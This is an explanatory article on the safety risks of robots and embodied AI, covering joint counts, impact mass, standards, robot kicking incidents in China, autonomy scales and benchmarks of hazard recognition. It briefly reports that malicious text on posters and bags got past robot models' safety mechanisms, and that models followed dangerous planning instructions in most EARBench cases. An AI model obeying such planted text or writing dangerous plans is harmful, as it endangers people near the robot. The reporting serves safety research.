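# Safety risks of robots and embodied AI as autonomy and degrees of freedom increase

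## Robots, hazards and the two quantities that vary

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a machine, such as a robot arm, a car or a legged robot. The hazards of such a machine depend largely on two quantities: how many separate motions its motors can make, and how much it decides without a person. A typical factory arm has six powered joints and decides almost nothing. A self-driving car makes nearly every driving decision but has only a few controls. Companies now sell humanoid robots that run on learned control, have dozens of powered joints and make a growing share of the decisions.

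Engineers have established methods for analysing the safety of robot arms and cars. Whether those methods work for humanoids is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some terminology.

### What makes a machine a robot

The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism that has actuators and some autonomy, and that travels, handles things or positions them. An actuator turns electrical, hydraulic or other energy into motion. In most robots it is an electric motor. A robot vacuum cleaner fits the definition because motors turn its wheels and brush, and it finds its own way round the furniture. ISO classes a remote-controlled arm as a "robotic device" instead, presumably because a person makes the decisions.

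A joint connects two rigid parts and lets one move relative to the other. A motor in the joint gives the machine an actuated degree of freedom, an independent motion that an actuator drives. We specify "actuated" because "degree of freedom" alone has two meanings. In mechanics, degrees of freedom are the numbers needed to describe the motion of a rigid body in space, at most three for position and three for orientation. In a draft of the next edition of the vocabulary, ISO (2025) uses only that meaning, limits the count to six and advises against using the term for a robot's motion, since readers could confuse it with the robot's axes.

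Robot makers use "degrees of freedom" to count powered motions. Universal Robots' *UR20 data sheet*, for a factory arm, lists "Degrees of freedom 6 rotating joints". Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), the sales sheet for the humanoid Atlas, gives 56, which is impossible in the strict sense of the term but clear as such a count.

ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. In practice, the degree of autonomy depends on how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does without a person, and for how long. Hardware fixes the number of joints, but autonomy can change from one minute to the next. Atlas, for example, has the same 56 degrees of freedom in all three operating modes that Boston Dynamics lists: autonomous operation, steering by a person through a virtual-reality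 headset, and control from a tablet.

"Embodied AI" is a looser term. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define it as AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. They place it at the overlap between classical robots, which have bodies but little ability to reason, and AI agents, which plan and act only in software. They concede that the name is partly marketing, meant to set recent products apart from ordinary robotics. No sharp line separates a clever robot from embodied AI, and the safety argument does not require one.

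It does matter where the controller, the part of the system that turns sensor readings into motor commands, comes from. For most factory arms, a programmer writes out the motions, and another engineer can read the program and check it. A learned policy is a controller produced by training. An algorithm adjusts a neural network, using recorded data or simulation, until the network's outputs score well, and nobody writes down the rule that links sensor readings to motor commands. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025), for a small Chinese humanoid, advertises both common training methods. Imitation learning fits the policy to recorded demonstrations, and reinforcement learning improves it by trial and error against a score.

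The most ambitious learned policies are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot motions. Perlo and colleagues explain that these models treat control as a prediction problem, predicting the next piece of a motion much as a language model predicts the next piece of a word.

### Hazard, harm, risk and failure range

On 3 January 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, was asleep on her floor when her robot vacuum sucked up her hair. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) reports that the pain woke her and that she called the fire department when she could not get loose. Two paramedics worked the hair out of the nozzle, and she lost several strands but escaped serious injury. Dawn reported that the machine had apparently treated the hair as dust, and neither account mentions a broken part.

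Safety engineers have a separate word for each element of this story. Most of the words come from ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machinery safety, which defines harm as physical injury or damage to health and a hazard as a potential source of harm (ISO, 2010). The suction and the turning brush were hazards whenever the vacuum ran. A hazardous situation exposes a person to a hazard, as happened when a head was on the floor in the vacuum's path. The hazardous event was the hair entering the vacuum, and the harm was the pain and the lost hair. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

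ISO 12100 defines harm narrowly, leaving out damage to pets, property and the environment. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) counts all of these, along with mental harm and economic loss, so a robot vacuum that knocks over a vase causes harm under the OPSS definition but not under ISO's. For machines heavy enough to hurt people, injury is the main concern under either definition.

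A machine's failure range is the set of different ways it can harm someone. ISO's definition of risk does not capture this. "Failure" here includes harm that occurs while every part works as designed, such as when a vacuum swallows someone's hair.

The number of ways a machine can fail, the likelihood of each failure and its severity are separate quantities, though people often conflate them. Suppose a bread slicer can injure someone in two ways, each of which happens once in a thousand hours of use, and a household robot can injure someone in two hundred ways, each of which happens once in a million hours. The slicer then injures someone every 500 hours on average and the robot every 5,000, so the robot has a hundred times as many ways to fail but causes a tenth as many injuries per hour of use. Which machine carries more risk still depends on severity. The robot is far safer if it leaves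 bruises and the slicer takes fingertips, but it may not be if a few of its two hundred failures are fatal.

Counting the ways a machine can cause harm matters because a hazard that nobody identifies gets no risk estimate and probably no guard. Under ISO 12100, a designer first sets out the limits of the machine (its uses, space and lifetime), then identifies the hazards, and only then estimates the risk of each one. A careful team can hope to list every hazard of a slicer. For a machine whose list is long and changes with every new task, the missing hazards may well account for most of the danger, and estimating the listed ones more precisely won't reduce it.

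The Changwon vacuum shows how the three things can change separately. If it were moved from a home where people sleep in beds to one where they sleep on the floor, which TimesLIVE notes is common in South Korea, the range of possible failures would stay the same, but one of those failures would become more likely.

Adding joints can give a robot new ways to cause harm. The vacuum maker Roborock (2025) launched the Saros Z70, which has a folding five-axis arm that picks up socks, sandals and other objects under 300 grams and puts them away. Unlike an ordinary vacuum, it can pinch a finger or leave a sandal where someone will trip on it. Roborock's precautions mostly reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. The arm stays off until the owner activates it in an app, there is a child lock and a stop button, and an arm that handles only light objects is unlikely to do much damage. These precautions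 don't eliminate the added hazards once the arm is on.

Roborock has also shown a prototype, the Saros Rover, with two wheeled legs that lift independently and carry it over stairs (Kolbow-Lehradt, *Vacuum bot Roborock Saros Rover climbs stairs with chicken legs*). A vacuum climbing stairs can fall on someone below. This new hazard comes from the combination of the legs and the decision to climb, as is typical of machines that gain joints and autonomy at once.

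### Three machines compared

Factory arms usually have six joints, because six well-placed joints can bring a tool to any position and angle within a useful region. KUKA's heavy KR QUANTEC and the lighter UR20 both have six. A self-driving car has steering, drive and brakes, which together control only two things, its direction and its speed.

The number of joint motors varies a good deal among humanoids. The standard G1 has 23 by Unitree's count, with six in each leg, five in each arm and one in the waist. Buyers of the research version can add two at the waist, two at each wrist and seven in each three-fingered hand, which brings the total to 43, about a third of them in the hands.

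| Machine | Powered motions | What it decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-joint factory arm | 6 | Almost nothing; it repeats a program that a person wrote for the task |
| Self-driving car | 3 (steering, drive, brakes) | Path, speed, and when to yield or stop, for a whole trip |
| Humanoid with learned control | 23 to 43 (G1, Unitree); 56 (Atlas, Boston Dynamics) | How to balance, step and grasp; in autonomous operation, also how to carry out the task |

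The middle column is reliable, since anyone with the machine can count its joints. The right-hand column is less certain for humanoids. Boston Dynamics writes that Atlas "works autonomously with minimal supervision", but that claim comes from a sales sheet, which also lists two modes in which a person is in control. How much a humanoid decides alone depends on the task and the customer.

"Humanoid" is hard to define. ISO's draft vocabulary defines a humanoid as a robot that has a body, head and limbs and looks and moves like a human. A study group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, declined to define the word because requiring any single feature would exclude some robots that people call humanoid. The group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller and other contributors, 2025), recommends classifying all robots by structure, capability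 and use.

The group collected data on more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. The average model is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, about the size of a small adult. Nearly all have a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. The G1 is much smaller than average, at 132 cm and about 35 kg, while Atlas is much larger, at 1.9 m and 90 kg, and can briefly lift 50 kg.

The two makers also tell buyers quite different things about how close people may come. For Atlas, Boston Dynamics lists human detection and "fenceless guarding", meaning protection without a physical fence. Unitree asks users to keep a safe distance between the robot and people.

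### Standards, certificates and laws

A standard is a written agreement on how to do something, such as how to assess the risk of a machine. Committees of specialists draft it. At ISO, national standards bodies then vote on the draft, and at least 75 per cent of those voting must approve it before it is published. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Other organisations also publish standards. Prather and Keller propose that, for humanoids, ASTM International should lead on test methods, the IEEE on measures of performance and ISO on safety thresholds.

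A certificate is a statement that a particular product meets a particular standard. A testing company usually issues it after examining the product, and the maker pays for the work. A certificate can be no better than the standard behind it. If the standard doesn't cover falls, a buyer can't learn from the certificate whether the robot is likely to fall over.

Legislatures pass laws, which bind everyone they cover. Regulators, public authorities such as OPSS, enforce these laws and can typically order a dangerous product off the market. Laws on machinery tend to state broad goals and leave the engineering detail to standards, so the two need to keep pace with each other, which doesn't always happen.

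The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and ISO and its European counterpart are revising ISO 12100 to match, as the testing company Intertek (2025) describes. The European Commission had asked for the supporting standards by 20 January 2026, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, but the revision was not finished by then. DIN, the German standards body, lists a July 2026 draft, *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), that was open for public comment until 14 September. The regulation will almost certainly start to apply before the new edition of ISO 12100, the most basic standard under it, is ready.

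### The question

Prather and Keller write that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, and that simply extending current safety requirements to humanoids will not be enough. Perlo and colleagues find the policies for industrial robots and self-driving cars insufficient for embodied AI in general. Both groups are arguing for new rules, but "insufficient" could mean that an existing method produces wrong results for a humanoid, that it assesses the motors correctly but does not cover the learned policy, or that it needs only new numbers.

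Each safety method that engineers built for robot arms and cars has to be re-examined for a machine with dozens of powered joints and a learned controller. If a method fails, the remedy depends on whether the joints or the autonomy caused the failure. A designer can lock a joint or leave it out, but removing autonomy means putting a person back in charge, which for many buyers would defeat the purpose of the robot.

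## What each added joint changes

Locking or omitting a joint improves safety only if that joint makes the robot more dangerous. Whether it does depends partly on the robot's geometry, regardless of the controller. An extra joint can change where the robot can reach, where it can trap a finger, how its body can move while its hand stays still, and how hard it hits. These effects grow at very different rates as the robot gains joints.

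### Reach, pinch points and elbows

A rigid bar one metre long, with a motor at one end, sweeps a flat disc. Adding a second joint at right angles to the first lets the bar sweep a ball of about 4.2 cubic metres. Further joints enlarge the ball only if they make the arm longer, but they add routes inside it. An arm with an elbow, unlike the rigid bar, can reach round a post to someone standing behind it.

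Legs and wheels move the entire space a robot can reach. A fence protects people from a bolted-down arm because the arm can never reach past a known boundary. A walking robot reaches about as far at any one instant, but that boundary moves as it walks.

Adding joints to a robot increases the number of potential pinch points faster than it increases reach. Any two rigid parts that close on each other can trap a limb. A robot with n joints has n + 1 rigid parts, or links, counting its base or trunk, so it has n(n+1)/2 pairs of links. This formula holds for branching bodies as well as simple chains, since each joint adds one link. A robot with six joints has 21 pairs. The research version of Unitree's G1 has 29 joints and 435 pairs without its optional hands, and 43 joints and 946 pairs with them.

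These figures are upper limits, because some pairs, such as the two shoulders, never meet, and three joints packed into one hip leave almost no gap that could catch a finger. A designer can rule out those pairs, then cover the remaining gaps or stop the joints before the gaps close. But someone has to check every pair first, which takes much longer for 435 pairs than for 21.

Elbows and knees cause a different problem, because an elbow can sometimes move while the hand stays still. A typical six-joint factory arm can hold its hand at a given position and angle in at most eight postures. A seventh joint makes the number infinite. A human arm has seven such motions, so a person can lay a palm flat on a table and still swing the elbow up and down. Each arm of the 29-joint G1 also has seven.

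The same arithmetic applies to the G1's whole body, which has 35 degrees of freedom, 29 from the joints and six from the position and orientation of the trunk. Planting both feet and holding a crate still with both hands removes 24 of them. The remaining 11 let the hips, knees and elbows move while the crate stays still, so watching the crate gives a co-worker no warning that an elbow is about to move.

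### Impact mass depends on posture

A person whom a robot arm hits doesn't feel the arm's full weight. What counts is its effective mass, the mass that the arm in effect brings to the point of contact. The roboticist Oussama Khatib showed that this depends on the arm's posture and on the direction of the blow, as *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) explains. The usual formula is

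m = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

where u is the direction of the blow, M describes how strongly the arm's mass resists acceleration at each joint, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. M and J both change as the arm bends. An outstretched arm gives way easily when something pushes it sideways and hardly at all when something pushes along its length.

The ISO technical specification on robots that work beside people, TS 15066, allows a much simpler rule, which takes half the total mass of the moving parts and adds the payload. This gives the same number for every posture. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) attributes the half-mass figure to the 2025 edition of ISO's industrial robot standard as well.

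The ISO rule's figure for effective mass can be too high or too low, depending on the arm's posture. *3D Collision-Force-Map* approximates a six-joint arm, the UR10e, with three links of 13, 4 and 4 kg that move in one plane. The rule gives 10.5 kg for this arm. If each link is a uniform rod, the formula gives about 5.3 kg, or half the rule's figure, for a downward blow when the arm stretches out horizontally with its last link pointing down. If the arm folds so that the first link rises at 75 degrees, the second comes down at 75 degrees, and the hand is close to the base, the formula gives about 16 kg. The rule's figure is then about a third too low. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, also notes that the true figure can be higher or lower than the nominal one.

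How much this matters depends on whether the struck body part can recoil. In a standard model of impact, the peak force is the speed multiplied by √(μk), where k is the stiffness of the body part and μ is the reduced mass. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives μ as 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H), where m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is the mass of the body part. Increasing the robot's effective mass from 5.3 to 16 kg raises the force on a free 0.6 kg hand by only about 4 per cent, because the hand moves away. If the hand is pinned against a table, the same increase raises the force by about three quarters. Posture therefore matters most at pinch points, and extra joints create more of them.

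An arm can use the better formula, which takes the effective mass in its current posture, while it works. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity* describes a UR10e that estimates the force of each contact as it happens and stops or continues depending on the estimate. One version of the controller uses this formula, and another uses the fixed half-mass.

A humanoid needs the better formula more than an arm does, because the fixed rule would give 45 kg for both a fingertip and a hip on the 90 kg Atlas.

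### Hands, and what they hold

Holding an object also changes how hard a robot arm hits in a collision. *Safe Robotic Grasping* (2017) points out that earlier work on safe arms had ignored this, and it calculates the effective mass of an arm holding an object. A robot can then choose the grip that would make a later collision gentler.

The type of object is usually a bigger worry than its weight, though. A robot holding a kitchen knife can cut someone, and one holding a pan of hot oil can burn someone or start a fire. Finger joints barely change a robot's reach or impact mass, but they probably add more kinds of hazard than any other joints because they determine what it can hold. A second hand lets the robot lift things too large for one hand, but also lets it crush something between the two. Prather and Keller write that humanoids are still far less dexterous than the human hand, which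 creates hazards in fine work.

Their IEEE study group sketched two scales that fit this geometry fairly well, one for manipulation and one for locomotion.

| Level | Manipulation | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Fixed to its surroundings |
| 1 | One manipulator with fewer than 3 degrees of freedom, such as a shelf lifter | Mobile, and stable when switched off |
| 2 | One manipulator with at least 3, such as a typical factory arm | Upright only through active balancing |
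| 3 | Several manipulators with at least 3 each, in separate workspaces | Balances, and also steps or jumps |
| 4 | Several manipulators with at least 3 each, in partly shared workspaces | Climbs or grasps for support, for example with a handrail |

On these scales, a factory arm is at level 2 for manipulation and 0 for locomotion, a self-driving car is at 0 and 1, and a G1 is at 4 and 3. The group offers the scales only as examples for a future standards committee. Past the third joint, the manipulation level depends on how many arms there are and whether they can meet, rather than on the number of joints. A higher level roughly means that a robot is harder to control, but not necessarily more dangerous. A heavy factory arm can hit much harder than a G1, even though its levels are lower.

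### Why nobody can test every posture

Suppose an engineer wants to check every posture of a robot and settles for a coarse grid of ten positions per joint. If a joint turns through 270 degrees, neighbouring positions are 30 degrees apart, and a hand half a metre from the joint travels 26 cm between them, leaving a gap large enough for a child's head.

Even so, six joints give 10⁶ postures, which would take nearly 12 days to check at one per second. Twenty-nine joints give 10²⁹, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about three trillion years.

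Harm depends on speed as well as posture, since a hand can pass through the same point slowly or quickly. Allowing ten possible speeds for each joint squares the counts, to 10¹² and 10⁵⁸. At one check per second, testing the six-joint arm would now take over 30,000 years. Exhaustive testing is therefore impractical even for an ordinary factory arm, without counting the people and objects around it.

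Engineers get some of this back from the structure of the problem, in varying amounts:

- **Symmetry** gives little. A humanoid's left side mirrors its right, which halves the count to 5 × 10²⁸.
- **Limits on joint range** give more. Halving the range of all 29 joints divides the count by 2²⁹, or about 540 million, and leaves roughly 2 × 10²⁰.
- **Independence** gives more still, for some hazards. Whether the G1's hand can trap something against its foot depends only on the joints between them: seven in the arm, three in the waist and six in the leg. An engineer can therefore take the 435 pairs one at a time, with at most 10¹⁶ postures each. Balance doesn't split up this way, because every limb shifts the centre of mass.
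- **Smoothness** closes the gaps in the grid. A point one metre from a joint moves at most one centimetre when the joint turns by a hundredth of a radian. If two links are 10 cm apart in one posture, they stay apart in all sufficiently similar postures, so one check covers a small region. But 16 joints have to share those 10 cm, which leaves each about a third of a degree. The result is rigorous, but the grid has to be much finer.

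Smoothness also breaks down at contact. The force on a foot jumps when the foot touches the floor, even if the motion was gradual until then.

A limit on speed works better than any of these, because it caps the energy of a blow in every posture without anyone having to test each one. A factory arm that repeats one program avoids most of the problem, because its postures form a single path that a technician can watch from start to finish at low speed. A huge number of postures becomes a serious problem when a controller can choose freely among them. Instead of checking every posture in advance, a computer can check the link pairs in the robot's current posture as it moves, though such monitors also have limits.

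### Do more joints mean more danger?

The claim sounds obvious, but it depends on three premises:

1. Each added joint gives the robot new motions.
2. New motions give it new ways to harm someone.
3. A robot with more ways to harm someone does more harm, or worse harm.

The first is true of nearly any powered joint, though one that only tilts a camera doesn't add much.

An added joint usually adds hazards, such as pinch points, but it can also remove some. A seven-joint arm can move its elbow aside when someone bumps into it while keeping its hand in place. It can also move into a posture in which it would hit less hard. *Safe Robotic Grasping* describes earlier work that lowered effective mass by combining the spare motions of a wheeled base and the arm mounted on it.

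Spare joints also help when a motor fails. If one joint of a seven-joint arm locks, the other six can often still put down a full cup without spilling it, whereas a six-joint arm generally has no spare joint. But a robot with 29 motors will have a motor fault nearly five times as often as one with six motors of the same quality, and the fault may occur in a limb that has no spare joint. Each of the G1's legs has six joints and no spare, so a failed knee motor may well cause a fall.

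The third premise is false. A 1,500 kg car moving at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy and can kill a pedestrian while driving straight. A 35 kg G1 humanoid walking at two metres per second has 70 joules. The car has about 2,000 times as much energy as the humanoid, with a small fraction of its joints.

Arms with many joints can also be light enough to make collisions gentle. *SAQIEL* (2024) describes a wire-driven arm whose effective mass never exceeds 0.94 kg, excluding the motors' rotors. By the same paper's calculation, a human arm reaches 2.6 kg. Two earlier seven-joint arms, LIMS1 and LIMS2, reach 1.5 and 2.1 kg. The three-link model of the UR10e has fewer than half as many joints, but its effective mass is 5.3 kg even at full stretch. Motor placement explains much of the difference. A motor at the wrist adds weight that the arm has to swing, so the LIMS arms have their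 elbow and wrist motors in the upper arm. A soft arm can be safer still, because it bends where a rigid one would push.

The number of joints mainly affects how many kinds of harm a robot can cause. The severity of each harm depends on the robot's mass, speed and energy, what it is holding, and which part of the body it hits. Locking joints therefore removes some hazards, while making the robot slower or lighter reduces the force of its impacts.

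If two robots have the same mass and speed, the one with more joints has more hazards to identify, so a hazard analysis is more likely to miss one.

### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in north-western China. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, identifies the robot as a G1. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes it as probably a G1 and the exact cause of the kick as not established.

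The robot had many joints, but it probably had little autonomy. Kowal describes a programmed routine of kung-fu moves. RT en Español, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents said staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. Both descriptions can be true, because show robots of this kind usually combine remote control with stored moves, according to TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*. If this robot worked that way, a person steered it and started the routine, and its own controller kept it upright.

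According to Kowal, the organisers said that the boy had no serious injuries and did not need to stay in hospital. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the parents accused the staff of indifference and went to the police, and that critics faulted the venue for not apologising. None of this explains why the show included a kick with children in range. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), from the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), notes that there was no solid barrier and that many children were watching from close by.

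In an earlier, more serious case, a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the mouth at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, on 12 November 2025, and she eventually lost four teeth. Her kindergarten group was standing in a circle around the robot. Her mother later watched the museum's video and said that a staff member steered the robot closer, and that it took two steps forward and spun with a leg raised, though the girl had not moved, according to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an operating error during a training rehearsal. The museum's contractor settled with the family in August 2026, and the robot shows continue, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026).

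The two kicks were similar, so much of the difference in injury must come from where they landed. The joints let one robot dance, walk and kick, so a child watching it dance had little reason to expect a kick. The legs also moved the danger zone forward, by two steps in Xiangyang.

Operators can solve both problems without a more intelligent robot. One amusement-park manager, whom China Newsweek identifies by the pseudonym Huang Nan, bans large, fast movements while the park's robots interact with children. The park also posts a safety officer at every show and moves the crowd back before any large movement. Huang says the industry has no common standard and all such precautions are voluntary.

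## What autonomy changes

People probably chose most of the moves made by the robots that kicked two children in China. A robot that chooses its own moves can also hurt someone by choosing badly, even when all its motors and sensors work. How much autonomy widens the range of possible failures depends on what the word means, and people often confuse it with automation, learning or intelligence.

### Autonomy, automation, learning and intelligence

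Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the degree to which the machine decides and acts on its own. Learning refers to how the machine's controller was produced, and intelligence refers to how hard a problem the controller can solve.

A machine can have a lot of automation, autonomy, learning or intelligence and little of the others. A dishwasher is automated but decides almost nothing. A robot vacuum with hand-written rules has autonomy without learning. A humanoid robot that a person steers by remote control may balance using a learned policy, so it has learning but little autonomy. A chatbot that solves hard mathematics problems is intelligent but doesn't move anything.

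SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, avoids the word "autonomous", and its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains why. Robotics researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make their own decisions, but people gradually came to use it for anything automated. The word also hides whether a car depends on outside help, such as external data. And even the most advanced driving system obeys its user's commands, so it does not govern itself in the legal sense.

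### Scales of autonomy

SAE's taxonomy sorts driving systems into six levels according to what the person still has to do.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Dealing with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | System does one, person the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
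| 5 | System, wherever a typical driver could go | System | System |

Levels 1 to 4 apply only within the system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. The big step for safety is from Level 3 to Level 4. When a Level 3 system reaches its limits, a person has to take over. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to a reasonably safe stop by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder.

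SAE International says that its levels of driving automation are categories, not a ranking, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everyone else off their tracks. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A level depends on both what the system does and where it does it, so it means little unless the operating conditions are also given.

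Research papers often call robots autonomous without saying what that means. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 used "autonomous" only as a label. Another 235 defined autonomy or implied a definition, and 178 of those defined it as the absence of a human operator. By that definition, a robot that wanders at random scores high because nobody is steering it, while a remote-controlled robot and a swarm of drones under one operator both score low, even though the drones pursue goals and the remote-controlled robot would sit idle without its operator.

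Kim and colleagues instead propose six forms of autonomy. They cover how little the operator is involved, how far the robot pursues a goal, how far the robot and operator share control, how much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified beforehand, how much reasoning it does, and how much physical action it takes.

The changes that probably matter most for safety are that no operator is present and no one has specified in advance what the robot will do. A welding arm that repeats its program all night may have no operator, but an engineer has checked every motion. A humanoid that works out for itself how to clear a table in an empty house makes motions that no one has checked, while no one is watching.

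The IEEE study group outlined a scale for robot learning. At Level 0, programmers write everything. At Level 1, trained models do specific tasks within hand-written behaviour. At Level 2, a learned policy plans the actions and conventional control carries them out. At Level 3, the planning policy keeps learning while the robot works, and at Level 4, learning governs the whole system. A humanoid with learned leg control and hand-written plans roughly reverses Level 2, so it has no obvious place on the scale. Benjamin Beiter and four co-authors concede in the classification chapter of the group's report that any single scale limits how general and useful a classification can be.

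### Bad decisions with working parts

A household robot told to heat a sandwich in a metal bowl might put the bowl in the microwave, which may then catch fire even though the robot's camera identified the bowl correctly and its hand gripped it firmly. *EARBench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate a planning error. An engineer could find the same mistake in a factory arm's program by examining the program.

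A robot can also misinterpret what it sees or hears. "Bring Grandma her pills" is ambiguous if there are two bottles on the table, and the robot should ask which one. Perlo and colleagues point out that a vision-language-action model may misidentify an object and then make a plausible but unsafe plan based on that mistake.

Sometimes a robot gets its instructions from the wrong person. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a robot-safety lab called Convergent Robotics, describe trials with real robots in which malicious text on posters and bags got past the models' safety mechanisms. The attacks worked in varied lighting and from different distances and angles.

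Other instructions are clear and well meant but dangerous in context. A robot told to "give her the knife" should do so if she is cooking, but not if she is two years old. Researchers call such hazards semantic, because they depend on what the objects are and who is present. Limits on force and speed don't help much here, because a toddler can be hurt by a knife even if the robot hands it over slowly and gently.

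ISO 12100 requires a designer to look for every hazard, so Alt and colleagues go too far when they write that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. But the designer of a general-purpose robot can't know in advance which objects the robot will hand to whom.

Autonomy also means that a robot's mistakes can do damage for longer, because there may be no one around to notice them. If a robot leaves a gas ring on, it burns for perhaps a minute when the owner is in the kitchen, but for nine hours when the owner has gone to work. This mostly makes existing failures worse without adding new ones, although a few harms, such as a flooded flat, happen only after hours of neglect.

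### Supervisors who take over too late

The usual safeguard is a person who watches and steps in. SAE's Level 2 requires the driver to watch constantly while the car steers, accelerates and brakes. Level 3 lets the driver stop watching but still requires a prompt response when the car alerts them to take over. Both levels depend on a person staying ready for something that rarely happens, and people are bad at that. Under SAE's rules, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over, because the level describes the system's design rather than the user's behavior.

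At 108 km/h, a car travels 150 metres in the five seconds that a distracted driver might need to take over. Robots move more slowly but work much closer to people. A robot hand moving at one metre per second covers half a metre in half a second, so even an alert supervisor barely has time to notice and press a stop button.

Supervisors also get out of practice. Alt and colleagues cite the "ironies of automation", an old observation that once a machine runs a process, people lose the practical understanding they need to run it themselves. They then have to take over in exactly the situations the machine could not handle.

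Taking over from an autonomous system can itself be dangerous. SAE gives the example of a Level 4 car in a fast, closely spaced convoy. If the user asks to drive, the system may wait until the car has left the convoy, because a person may not be able to keep such a small gap safely. A humanoid carrying a washing machine down the stairs would pose a similar problem for anyone who suddenly took the controls.

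### One error in every robot

Robots with the same software share their mistakes, whereas human workers make different mistakes at different times. Suppose an update makes a household robot misjudge a certain kind of glass door, and each robot walks into one about once a year. The owner of a single robot would call it a freak accident, but a fleet of 10,000 would have about 27 a day.

Shared software also lets engineers correct a fault in every robot with one update. But the robots may have to stop work in the meantime, and Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down a fleet could require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make the shutdown faster, but it would also raise privacy problems and give attackers a way to reach every robot.

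### Tests of physical common sense

Researchers don't need to build a robot to test whether a planning model recognises semantic hazards. They can show the model a scene in words, pictures or video, give it a task, and grade the answer.

EARBench was an early test of whether AI models avoid dangers when planning tasks for robots. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write safety tips for 28 kinds of place, such as kitchens and factories. For each tip, GPT-4o then generated a scene and an instruction that could lead a robot to violate the tip. This produced 2,636 cases, half with text descriptions and half with images. On average, 95.75 per cent of the models' plans contained the danger. The lowest rate, from Gemini 1.5 Flash, was 93.67 per cent. Most of the plans were otherwise workable.

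The instructions pushed the models towards the danger, for example by asking for a metal bowl to be put in the microwave. The test therefore measured whether the models would follow dangerous instructions as well as whether they recognised the danger. The 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary chores would end badly. Prompts designed to make the models more careful improved their results by an average of 4 or 14 per cent, depending on the prompt.

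Models of the same generation did much better when asked only to judge safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV. On its questions based on hospital injury reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo gave the desired answer about 90 per cent of the time, while random guessing scored 49 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6 per cent over the whole benchmark. The most likely reason for the contrast with EARBench is that a model can identify metal in a microwave as dangerous and still write the plan the user asked for.

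*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested judgement and action separately with the second version of ASIMOV. This version draws on reports by about 100 American hospitals and on the physical limits of robots. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each image paired with a limit such as the weight the robot's arms can lift.

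The largest models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did worse on everything closer to a robot's actual work:

- **Effects of an action.** The best model was right 74 per cent of the time about whether an action would make an injury more or less likely.
- **Video.** GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less.
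- **Timing.** Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A hand moving at one metre per second covers 75 cm in that time.
- **The robot's own limits.** Models pointed to an object that they should have ruled out, for example because it was too heavy, in 38.6 to 75 per cent of the image tasks.

Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower. This is a problem for robots, which often need a quick answer from an onboard computer. Giving the models more time to reason helped, but a robot about to drop something doesn't have that time.

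*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), the most demanding recent test, gave sixteen models 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of frames. In each task, the model had to choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or take a precaution. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right response, identified the danger and proposed a workable next step.

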